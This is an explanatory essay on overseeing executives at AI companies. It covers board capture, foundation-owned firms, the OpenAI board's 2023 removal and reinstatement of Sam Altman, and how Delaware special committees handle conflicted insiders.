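# Governing AI companies when key insiders may be conflicted or captured

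## Why is it hard to oversee a powerful chief executive?

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence has a chief executive who runs it from day to day and a board of directors that can legally overrule or dismiss that person. Boards, board committees, trusts and outside regulators are all oversight bodies, meaning groups with formal power to check an executive. Their formal power is often large but hard to use, because the executive usually decides what they hear, employs the staff who would have to investigate, and may have picked some of their members. This is an old problem in every industry, but the stakes are unusually high when an AI company decides whether to release a model that could do serious harm.

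### Who sits over whom

Stockholders own the company and elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, choose the chief executive and other senior officers, who run the business. In the United States, the usual reference point is the law of Delaware, where a majority of Fortune 500 companies have incorporated, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who manage it. This power belongs to the directors, not the stockholders, which is perhaps the most important rule in corporate law, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a law-school text.

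A board normally acts by majority vote and can hand nearly all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. Large companies usually have at least three committees, for audit, pay and nominating new directors. The *Public Company Handbook*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists approving the hiring, firing and pay of executives among the full board's tasks.

The board can dismiss a chief executive, but in an ordinary company only the stockholders can vote a director out. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore lose the job and keep the board seat. Under the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder is someone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice. If the chief executive is also the controlling stockholder, the directors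 who could dismiss the executive keep their own seats only as long as the executive allows it.

### When a nonprofit or a trust appoints the directors

Some companies give stockholders' usual role to a body with no financial stake. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit above its business, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust that elects a majority of its directors. Northern Europe has much longer experience with such arrangements. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that nonprofit foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. A foundation's directors typically choose their own successors, receive fixed pay, and answer to no one who could remove them. This frees them from investors who want quick profits, but it also leaves no one with the power to step in if they become too lenient with the company's management.

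Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 of these Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. In 39% of them, the foundation's board and the company's board consisted of exactly the same people, who were in effect supervising themselves. Companies with no more than two shared directors earned 6.4% a year on their assets, against 3.8% for the rest. Companies did best when they shared some directors with the foundation, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, which in practice meant one or two people. Those with no overlap did worse than average. This is probably because one or two shared members keep the foundation informed without compromising its independence, though Hansmann and Thomsen offer this explanation as a conjecture.

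They also built a six-point index, based mostly on how separate the foundation was from the company. Each extra point was associated with 1.6 times higher odds that the chief executive changed in a given year. They could not tell dismissals from retirements, and the study is stronger evidence of correlation than of cause. It also measures profit, which a nonprofit that exists to keep AI safe may sometimes have to give up. The Danish results are therefore a guide to how boards behave, but not to how well they protect a public mission.

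A foundation can act when it wants to. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk through a special class of shares, and in October 2025 it fell out with the company's board over how quickly to replace directors. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, reported that the foundation prevailed. The chair, the vice chair and five other directors left at a meeting on 14 November, where stockholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen heads the foundation and was the company's chief executive until 2016. The foundation won this dispute about commercial strategy quickly and completely, and its leader now chairs the board it oversees.

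### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or social stake that could bias a decision-maker's judgment on a particular matter. Suppose a director owns part of a data-centre business and the board must vote on a contract with it. Under the Delaware Code, that director is not "disinterested", because the contract would bring a private benefit that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A family, financial or employment tie to someone with such a benefit can have the same effect. The remedy is fairly simple, as the director stays out of that vote and the other directors decide.

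Capture is a lasting condition in which an overseer serves the party it oversees because it depends on that party for appointments, information, money or future jobs. Danish law came close to requiring this for savings banks. From 1988 these banks could become stock companies controlled by foundations, and the bank's board had to fill a majority of the seats on the foundation's board with its own members. Excluding one director from one vote would not have helped, because the dependence affected every vote. Of 17 banks that converted, six survived to 2009. Some had failed after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed weak monitoring by the foundations. Parliament dropped the appointment rule in 2011.

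Delaware's rules deal much better with conflicts than with capture. They focus on a director's stake in a specific transaction, and they state that nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director isn't disinterested. Directors of listed companies who meet the stock exchange's independence criteria are also strongly presumed to be disinterested. A board could pass all of these tests even if most of its directors owed their seats to the chief executive.

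### How overseers come to depend on the executive

The best-supported explanation is the chief executive's control over board appointments. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied large, mid-sized and some smaller American companies from 1996 to 2010, and counted the directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. On average, these directors made up 47% of the board. When their share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, the link between poor performance and the chief executive's forced departure was about two-thirds weaker. Formally independent directors who joined after the chief executive monitored about as weakly as others who joined after. Only about a third of the average board was both independent and in place before the chief executive.

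The measure is rough because the three economists counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. However, a rule change helped them test whether co-option caused their results. In 2002 the American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors, and companies that fell short complied by appointing new ones, who all joined under the sitting chief executive. The reform was intended to strengthen boards, but it made many of them more co-opted. The main results broadly held up in that setting too.

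Boards also depend on executives for information. Directors are part-time, and the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. An officer even records the minutes of board meetings. The economic model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* explains why a chief executive might withhold information. Sharing more with the board brings better advice, but it also lets the board monitor more closely. Because an independent board monitors harder, the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it. If the model is right, replacing the chief executive's friends with independent directors may make the board tougher but less informed.

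Money can also weaken oversight. Boards normally set their own directors' pay. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises research finding that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, which protect managers, and that directors who cooperate in this receive higher pay. A director who holds shares also gains if a product launch raises the share price, and may lose by delaying it. The Danish foundations largely avoid these incentives, since their directors earned a little over $13,000 a year on average and had no stock options.

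Social ties are a less visible obstacle to oversight. In the model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), directors close to the chief executive make a board friendly, while former regulators and academics, who have reputations to protect, make it aggressive. The post cites OpenAI's quickly reversed removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as an extreme case of antagonism. Overseers can also absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary by spending time with its people. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss this as cultural capture and note that overseers may not realise it has happened.

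The prospect of a future job is mainly a concern with regulators, whose decisions it may sway. Carpenter and Moss describe an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry, and who left just over a year later for a senior post at a company the agency regulated. Threats can also sway regulators. In some models of capture, a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation.

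### What counts as proof of capture

Much of the modern debate about regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. It argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler looked at who gained from regulation. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. He also observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

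Carpenter and Moss think this kind of inference is too easy. Almost any rule benefits somebody, and an industry can gain from a rule by accident, or because the rule serves the public as well. A sound claim of capture, in their view, has to do the following:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
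- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest American case, but even its capture is not fully proven by this standard. They accept that the test may miss some real capture, but believe overdiagnosis is more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured regulator still does more good than having none, so evidence of some industry influence is a reason to try repairing the regulator before abolishing it. Capture can also loosen rules rather than tighten them, which they call corrosive capture.

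The public interest is the hardest part to apply. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims that Congress has put into statute. The founding documents of a company with a public mission could perhaps serve the same purpose, though mission statements tend to be vaguer than statutes. Intent is also hard to prove, because the party under suspicion is likely to hold the evidence. An oversight body that waits for such proof will usually act too late. It makes more sense to remove the sources of dependence early, when doing so doesn't require accusing anyone.

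### Fair process, and what it costs

Overseers can also get it wrong, or act out of rivalry, so the executive needs protection as well. Fair process has five elements:

- notice of the case;
- a chance to answer it;
- an unbiased decision-maker;
- stated reasons;
- a route of review.

Lawyers often work from a longer list that the American judge Henry Friendly drew up in 1975 for hearings before government agencies. As reproduced by Ballotpedia, it also includes the rights to call witnesses, know the opposing evidence, cross-examine and have a lawyer. A private company does not owe its chief executive all of this, and Delaware's section on officers does not require a hearing. But the basic idea has spread well beyond the places where the law requires it. *Fair Hearing* (Yeazell, 1986) describes the core as a right "to know why and to respond".

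Each protection has a drawback, and three tensions recur. One is over whether to tell an executive about an inquiry. Notice lets the executive respond, but it also gives them time to delete messages, pressure witnesses or rally investors before the overseers have met. However, a board that hasn't heard the executive's side may dismiss them over a misunderstanding that a short conversation would have cleared up.

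Making a board independent removes bias, but it also tends to remove inside knowledge. The Danish companies with no shared directors fit this pattern, as does the model in which an executive tells an independent board less.

Acting quickly limits harm but raises the risk of error. Careful procedure raises costs even in routine matters. Stigler cites a finding that the costs of federal review, including delay, made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. If a harmful product is already being released, a delay of weeks could do far more damage than that. The usual compromise is an interim hold, a temporary and reversible stop while the facts are established.

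### Judging a person and judging a product

How much process overseers owe an executive depends heavily on what they are deciding. To dismiss a chief executive for misconduct, a board has to judge what that person did and perhaps why. A mistake can ruin the person's reputation, and reinstatement may not repair it, so there is a strong case for giving notice and a real chance to answer.

A board can stop the release of an AI model without finding misconduct. Even if everyone involved acted honestly, the model may be too dangerous, or the tests may be too limited to show whether it is. The board can ask whether the evidence of safety is good enough without judging the executive's motives, and it can reverse its decision a week later if better evidence arrives. A mistaken hold would reduce revenue and perhaps let competitors get ahead, and a faction on the board could use repeated holds to force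 out an executive it dislikes. But these harms fall mostly on the company, and giving reasons for each hold and setting a fixed expiry date would limit them.

When the chief executive supplies the safety evidence, directors who suspect that the test results are misleading have reason to doubt both the model's safety and the executive's conduct. They can still make the two decisions at different speeds. They can hold the release that day because they can no longer rely on the results, and give the executive proper notice and time to respond before deciding whether anyone lied.

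## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused the company's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Most of the main figures testified under oath about two years after the events. Several had money or a reputation at stake, but their accounts largely agree on the order of events.

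### How the directors built their case

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. The board could act on its doubts only because several directors then left, for various reasons. Six remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors who did not work for the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

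Toner traced the decision back to Sutskever, who had approached the board with his own concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He produced a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

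Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already tried raising her complaints with Altman. In a September 2022 document that she apparently shared with him, she described "constant panic" over projects and people and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

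The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. It included a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. The memo also named people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever could not remember any discussion of interviewing them, and when a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." Each interview would have risked word reaching Altman, but Sutskever did not give that as his reason. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

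The directors had the memo, but they also spoke to Murati. Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision.

### What the directors objected to

Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of the board's own processes. Her examples, and those of the other witnesses, were fairly specific:

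- The board did not hear about the release of ChatGPT from Altman. Toner found out when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.
- Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.
- He gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, Toner has said.
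- Senior managers told the board they could not rely on what he said to them.

Murati gave the most concrete evidence on safety. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The memo appears to cover the same episode. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review, and that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her, but a short conversation with Kwon would have been the obvious way to check whether it was true.

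Any one of these items alone probably would not have led a board to remove its chief executive. Together they mattered because the directors relied on Altman for much of their information. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom.

Two of the four directors also had personal reasons to be at odds with Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI* that Altman lied to try to get her off the board. Altman also reportedly reduced Sutskever's role that month. Because of these quarrels, the directors were not the unbiased decision-makers that fair process requires, and an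 outside investigator would have been worth having. The allegations could still be true, and the attempt to remove Toner may itself have been part of the misconduct.

### The vote and the explanation

On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove a director by written consent, without notice or a meeting, so four of the six directors were enough. Altman learned of it on a video call the next day, minutes before the decision took effect. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours.

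Secrecy had made the vote possible. Nothing leaked, so Altman had no chance to win over a director or rally his staff beforehand. Given how fast he organised once he knew, Sutskever's fear was probably realistic. But the directors now needed the cooperation of people they had deliberately kept uninformed, and they told those people very little.

The public announcement accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Lightcap then told employees that the reason was a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or anything to do with safety or finances (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, received no warning. He testified that he asked directors for specifics and got no clear answers. He called the episode "amateur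 city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Meanwhile, McCauley said, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Murati's position did the board even more harm. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how things turned out, and showed no interest in telling her team that she had helped bring about the removal. By Sunday evening Murati was discussing with Altman how he might return, and the two exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours. She testified that she stood by her criticisms of Altman, but that they were "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead clearly. The directors may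 have mistaken her complaints about Altman for a wish to see him dismissed.

### Five days of pressure

By Saturday, investors were planning to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and the withdrawal of computing power, according to anonymous sources in a Forbes report that Oreskovic relayed. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a director of a nonprofit meant to make AI safe and beneficial, but it offered nothing to employees worried about their jobs. The same weekend, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever said Toner was the most supportive of it, but she disputes his account.

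On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision, because Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman "together with colleagues" (Fortune, 2023). Nadella later testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them, according to The American Bazaar. He had offered to take every OpenAI employee.

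On Monday 20 November the staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. By one count, 745 of 770 employees signed, while Field gives the total as more than 750. They attacked how the board had dismissed Altman and objected to Murati's replacement. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, signed too.

Money was part of the reason employees signed. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and according to Fortune (2023), the deal was almost certain to fail unless Altman came back. But signing did not necessarily mean that someone thought Altman was honest or wanted to protect a payout. Sutskever said he signed to save the company from destruction and had not been concerned about losing his equity. According to an account published by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell,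 who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. GeekWire reports that Altman was texting Microsoft's leaders that day about who should sit on the new board. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. When Microsoft's president called Summers too risky, Altman asked whether they could "live with it". Nadella testified that OpenAI was free to ignore his suggestions and that Altman had started these discussions.

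The board Altman had proposed took office. He returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever resigned as directors, leaving only D'Angelo of the four who had voted to remove Altman.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's removal. Altman had helped to choose the directors who oversaw the investigation of him. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

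The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and much of it supports the old board. According to the summary, the November announcement accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and the directors acted within their "broad discretion". The firm also found that they had believed the removal would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

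WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. The firm also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That left open whether the dismissal was a reasonable choice, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to. The special committee went further and recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. The board did so with "full confidence", and Altman regained his board seat.

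The review also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Toner had likewise denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work. This is compatible with her complaint that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. She objected that the directors could not rely on what he told them, which is a problem even when the product is harmless.

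OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. In its summary, the company did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or say whether Altman had misled the directors about ChatGPT, the startup fund or the safety reviews. The new directors had access to WilmerHale's findings, but employees, investors and the public had to rely on the directors' account of them.

### Altman's defence and the verdict

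Altman has never accepted the directors' description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury in May 2026. He called the removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little reason for it beyond the charge that he lacked candour, according to Quartz (2026). That weekend he messaged Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away" if it would help. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised some of the company's legal tactics, called him "no more flawed than anyone" in a post that thezvi quotes. Taylor and Summers later wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming".

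The WilmerHale review, which had access to thousands of documents, is probably the best evidence in Altman's favour. Taylor and Summers's testimony that he was open is weaker, because it concerns his dealings with a new board that had every reason to watch him. But under oath, Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all questioned his honesty. Their accounts are not fully independent, because the memo relied heavily on Murati, but Toner and McCauley were also describing their own dealings with him as directors.

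The trial did not resolve the dispute. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. He told the jury that a board could not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he assumed Musk's version of the facts was true, and the jury never ruled on it. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether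 the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### Would a better process have held?

There is a good case that the directors lost because they prepared poorly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had some advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but no full inquiry to draw on when Nadella asked for specifics. They also had no successor who would publicly defend the decision. Thezvi argues that the removal would have worked if those involved had explained their reasons from the start and carried it out well, and that Murati could have become the permanent chief executive.

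This may put too much weight on explanation, since Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons better than almost anyone and both still signed the letter. Murati told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive, but she was unwilling to defend the decision in public. The directors could have asked her to commit to that before they appointed her. If she had refused, they could have waited or found someone else.

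More investigation would also have put the secrecy at risk. Each extra witness might have told Altman, and publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati as its main source. The board might have eased this problem by temporarily suspending Altman's powers and commissioning a fast outside inquiry. The directors could then have secured the documents and heard his answer before making a final decision. Staff might have rebelled against a suspension too, but it would have been harder to complain that the board had condemned him without a hearing.

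### Or was the board bound to lose?

The opposite view is that no procedure could have withstood employees with valuable shares and a partner ready to hire them all. Microsoft had the money and computing power to rebuild much of OpenAI in-house. Sutskever's reversal is strong evidence for this view. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he gave way within days once he thought the company might collapse.

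Still, the staff's position was less secure than it looked from how many had signed. Fortune noted that employees stood to lose a lot if Altman went to Microsoft, because the share sale would probably fail. Their shares gave them a strong reason to demand his return, but also a reason to hesitate before leaving. Nobody knows how many would have left, since the board gave in before they had to choose. The threat was credible largely because almost everyone had signed it. If a few respected leaders had defended the board on the first day, the staff might have split.

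Microsoft's support for Altman may not have been fixed either. Nadella wanted to protect Microsoft's investment and keep OpenAI's leading people from going to Google or Musk. If the board had called him beforehand with documented reasons and a successor the researchers trusted, he might have decided that backing the new leadership was safer, though he might also have warned Altman.

Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances considerably, though one case is not enough to tell by how much. Microsoft could still have hired the staff, and employees would still have stood to gain from the share sale. The four directors who dismissed Altman could legally have stayed, because they were a majority of the board and OpenAI had no stockholders who could vote the nonprofit's directors out. They gave way because they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no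 employees.

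## How does a special committee keep conflicted people out of a decision?

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale through a special committee. Such a committee is a group of disinterested directors with a defined mandate, its own advisers and the power to decide a matter on which others are conflicted. Boards mostly form these committees when an executive or a large stockholder wants to do business with the company, or when someone has sued its leaders. Much of the law on them comes from Delaware, where judges have been deciding since the early 1980s how far to trust directors who judge their own colleagues.

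### How a committee works, step by step

In 2016 the software company Oracle wanted to buy a smaller one, NetSuite. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and executive chairman, had a large stake in both, so he stood to gain if Oracle paid too much. *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, an opinion by Delaware's chief justice (Seitz, 2025), describes how the board kept Ellison out of the decision.

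Ellison left the room when managers first presented the idea to the board, and two months later the other directors formed a special committee without him. The resolution that creates a committee sets out what its members can decide. Oracle's committee had full control of the transaction. A committee that can only make recommendations leaves the final choice with a board that may include or depend on the conflicted person.

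The board chose three directors who had reported no conflicts and whom its lawyers had recommended. The committee then hired its own law firm and investment bank. It picked Moelis as its bank largely because Moelis had suggested alternatives to NetSuite and shown that it could challenge Oracle's managers. A bank that hoped for more work from Ellison might have been less willing to challenge them.

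A committee also needs information that the company's managers hold. Delaware's corporation law, as restated in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), lets any director examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper, and a court can order it to hand over the records. However, a director has to know that a record exists before asking for it.

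The committee's power to refuse helped it bargain. It offered $100 a share, and NetSuite asked for $125. After another round, the members were ready to abandon the deal, and NetSuite lowered its price. They settled on $109, which NetSuite's largest independent stockholder thought was far too low. Oracle's stockholders sued anyway. After a ten-day trial, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, found that neither Ellison nor Oracle's management had tainted the negotiations, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in January 2025.

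The separation was incomplete, though, because the committee still needed the managers who worked with Ellison. Safra Catz, one of the two chief executives who had succeeded him, attended many of the committee's meetings and advised it on price. She did not tell the members about a phone call with NetSuite's chairman. Ellison had earlier assured the chairman that after a takeover he would report to Ellison or Catz's co-chief executive, and Ellison never told the committee about this assurance.

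### Misconduct and lawsuits

Other committees investigate misconduct. Some only report back to the board, as OpenAI's did when it recommended endorsing Altman's return. Others can act on what they find. In 2007 the Court of Chancery upheld a special committee's decision to remove the chipmaker Atmel's founder as chief executive, according to the law firm Morris James.

A special litigation committee decides whether the company should sue its own leaders. Boards usually form one in response to a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues those leaders on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Directors normally control the company's legal claims, but they can't credibly decide whether to sue themselves. So the board appoints committee members with no stake in the case, often people who have just joined the board, to pursue the claims, settle them or ask the court to dismiss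 them. According to Myers's *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, the members consider the legal merits as well as drawbacks such as bad publicity and managers' lost time.

### How the courts test a committee

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a deal in which Signal, a company that owned just over half of UOP, bought the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study found that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal paid $21, and UOP's independent directors never saw the study. The court ruled that people on both sides of a deal must prove its "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair. It added in a footnote that the result could have been entirely different if UOP had used an independent committee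 to negotiate. The law firm Robinson Bradshaw notes that boards have increasingly relied on committees since then.

*Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) is the standard example of a committee that failed. Tremont bought a large block of shares from another company controlled by the investor Harold Simmons. All three committee members had earlier ties to Simmons or his companies. The chair had been a well-paid consultant to those companies, and the other two members left most of the work to him. The committee's advisers had also done business with Simmons's companies. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that the committee had not acted independently, so the defendants still had to prove that the deal was fair.

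Litigation committees face a different test because they ask a court to end a case before trial. In 1975 a stockholder sued ten officers and directors of Zapata, an oil-services company. Four years later the remaining directors appointed two new ones and made them a committee whose decision would be "final". The committee concluded that the company should drop the case. In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a committee could have this power, but warned that directors judging other directors might feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy (quoted in Sidley's *Court of Chancery Issues Reminder Regarding Utility of Properly Formed SLCs*, 2021).

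The court therefore set up a two-step review. The company must first show that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then use the court's own business judgment to decide whether the case should end, so even an independent committee can lose. Myers reports that New York's courts, by contrast, check only the members' independence and the adequacy of their investigation, while Iowa's highest court refused to defer to such committees at all. The claims against Zapata's directors settled just before trial.

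The best-known test of a special committee's independence came at Oracle in 2003, long before the NetSuite deal. Ellison and three other directors had sold shares weeks before the company announced disappointing results, with Ellison alone selling over $894 million worth. Two directors who joined later investigated whether Oracle should sue the four. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended against suing.

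Both members of Oracle's special committee were professors at Stanford University. One defendant also taught there and had once taught one of them. Another was a Stanford graduate who had directed millions of dollars to the university. Ellison had given it millions and had been considering $170 million for a scholarship programme. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the judge, Strine (2003), refused to end the case because the company had not removed a reasonable doubt about the professors' impartiality, though he did not find that they were biased. The following year the court gave judgment for the defendants without a trial. The committee may have been right about the merits, but Oracle could not rely on its work because of who its members were.

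Members' conduct can also disqualify them. Strine mentions a litigation committee at the healthcare company HealthSouth whose chair publicly cleared the chief executive before the committee had investigated.

Judges still apply this approach. In a 2026 case about Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, one member of a two-person committee testified that he would sue the defendants without hesitation. The Court of Chancery considered his testimony irrelevant, according to Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* (2026). Defendants had invested early in his start-up and advised it, and he had close ties to one defendant's venture capital firm. An AI company that recruits its directors from the same small circle of founders and investors could easily have this problem.

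### Which deals now need which protections

Delaware courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted properly and don't second-guess them. Companies want to avoid the much more demanding entire fairness standard. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called MFW, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to a controlling stockholder's buyout of the other stockholders. The buyer had to promise from the outset that the deal would go ahead only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders approved it. The committee also had to be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the deal for good.

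In 2024 the same court ruled in a case about Match Group, the dating-app company, that other deals between a company and its controlling stockholder needed both protections too if they were to escape entire fairness. It also required every member of the committee to be independent. Many companies thought this went too far. In March 2025 the legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of the corporation law. The section now protects directors, officers and controlling stockholders from claims that they breached their duties if the company does the following:

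| Type of deal | What is enough |
|---|---|
| With a director or officer | Approval by a majority of the disinterested directors, or by disinterested stockholders. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve or recommend it before the first route is open. |
| With a controlling stockholder | Approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors who have power to negotiate and reject the deal, or by disinterested stockholders |
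| A controlling stockholder taking the company private | Both the committee and the stockholder vote |

The directors must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. The stockholders' vote must be informed and uncoerced, and it needs only a majority of the votes cast. For all three types, defendants can instead prove that the deal was fair.

The statute is looser than MFW in two ways. It doesn't require that the committee have its own advisers or that a stockholder vote be promised from the outset. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21, Confirming Statutory Safe Harbors* (2026) describes the early promise as still required for going-private deals, but the statute's text only requires the promise to be in place when the deal goes to stockholders. A controlling stockholder may therefore be able to offer the vote late in the bargaining in return for a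 better price.

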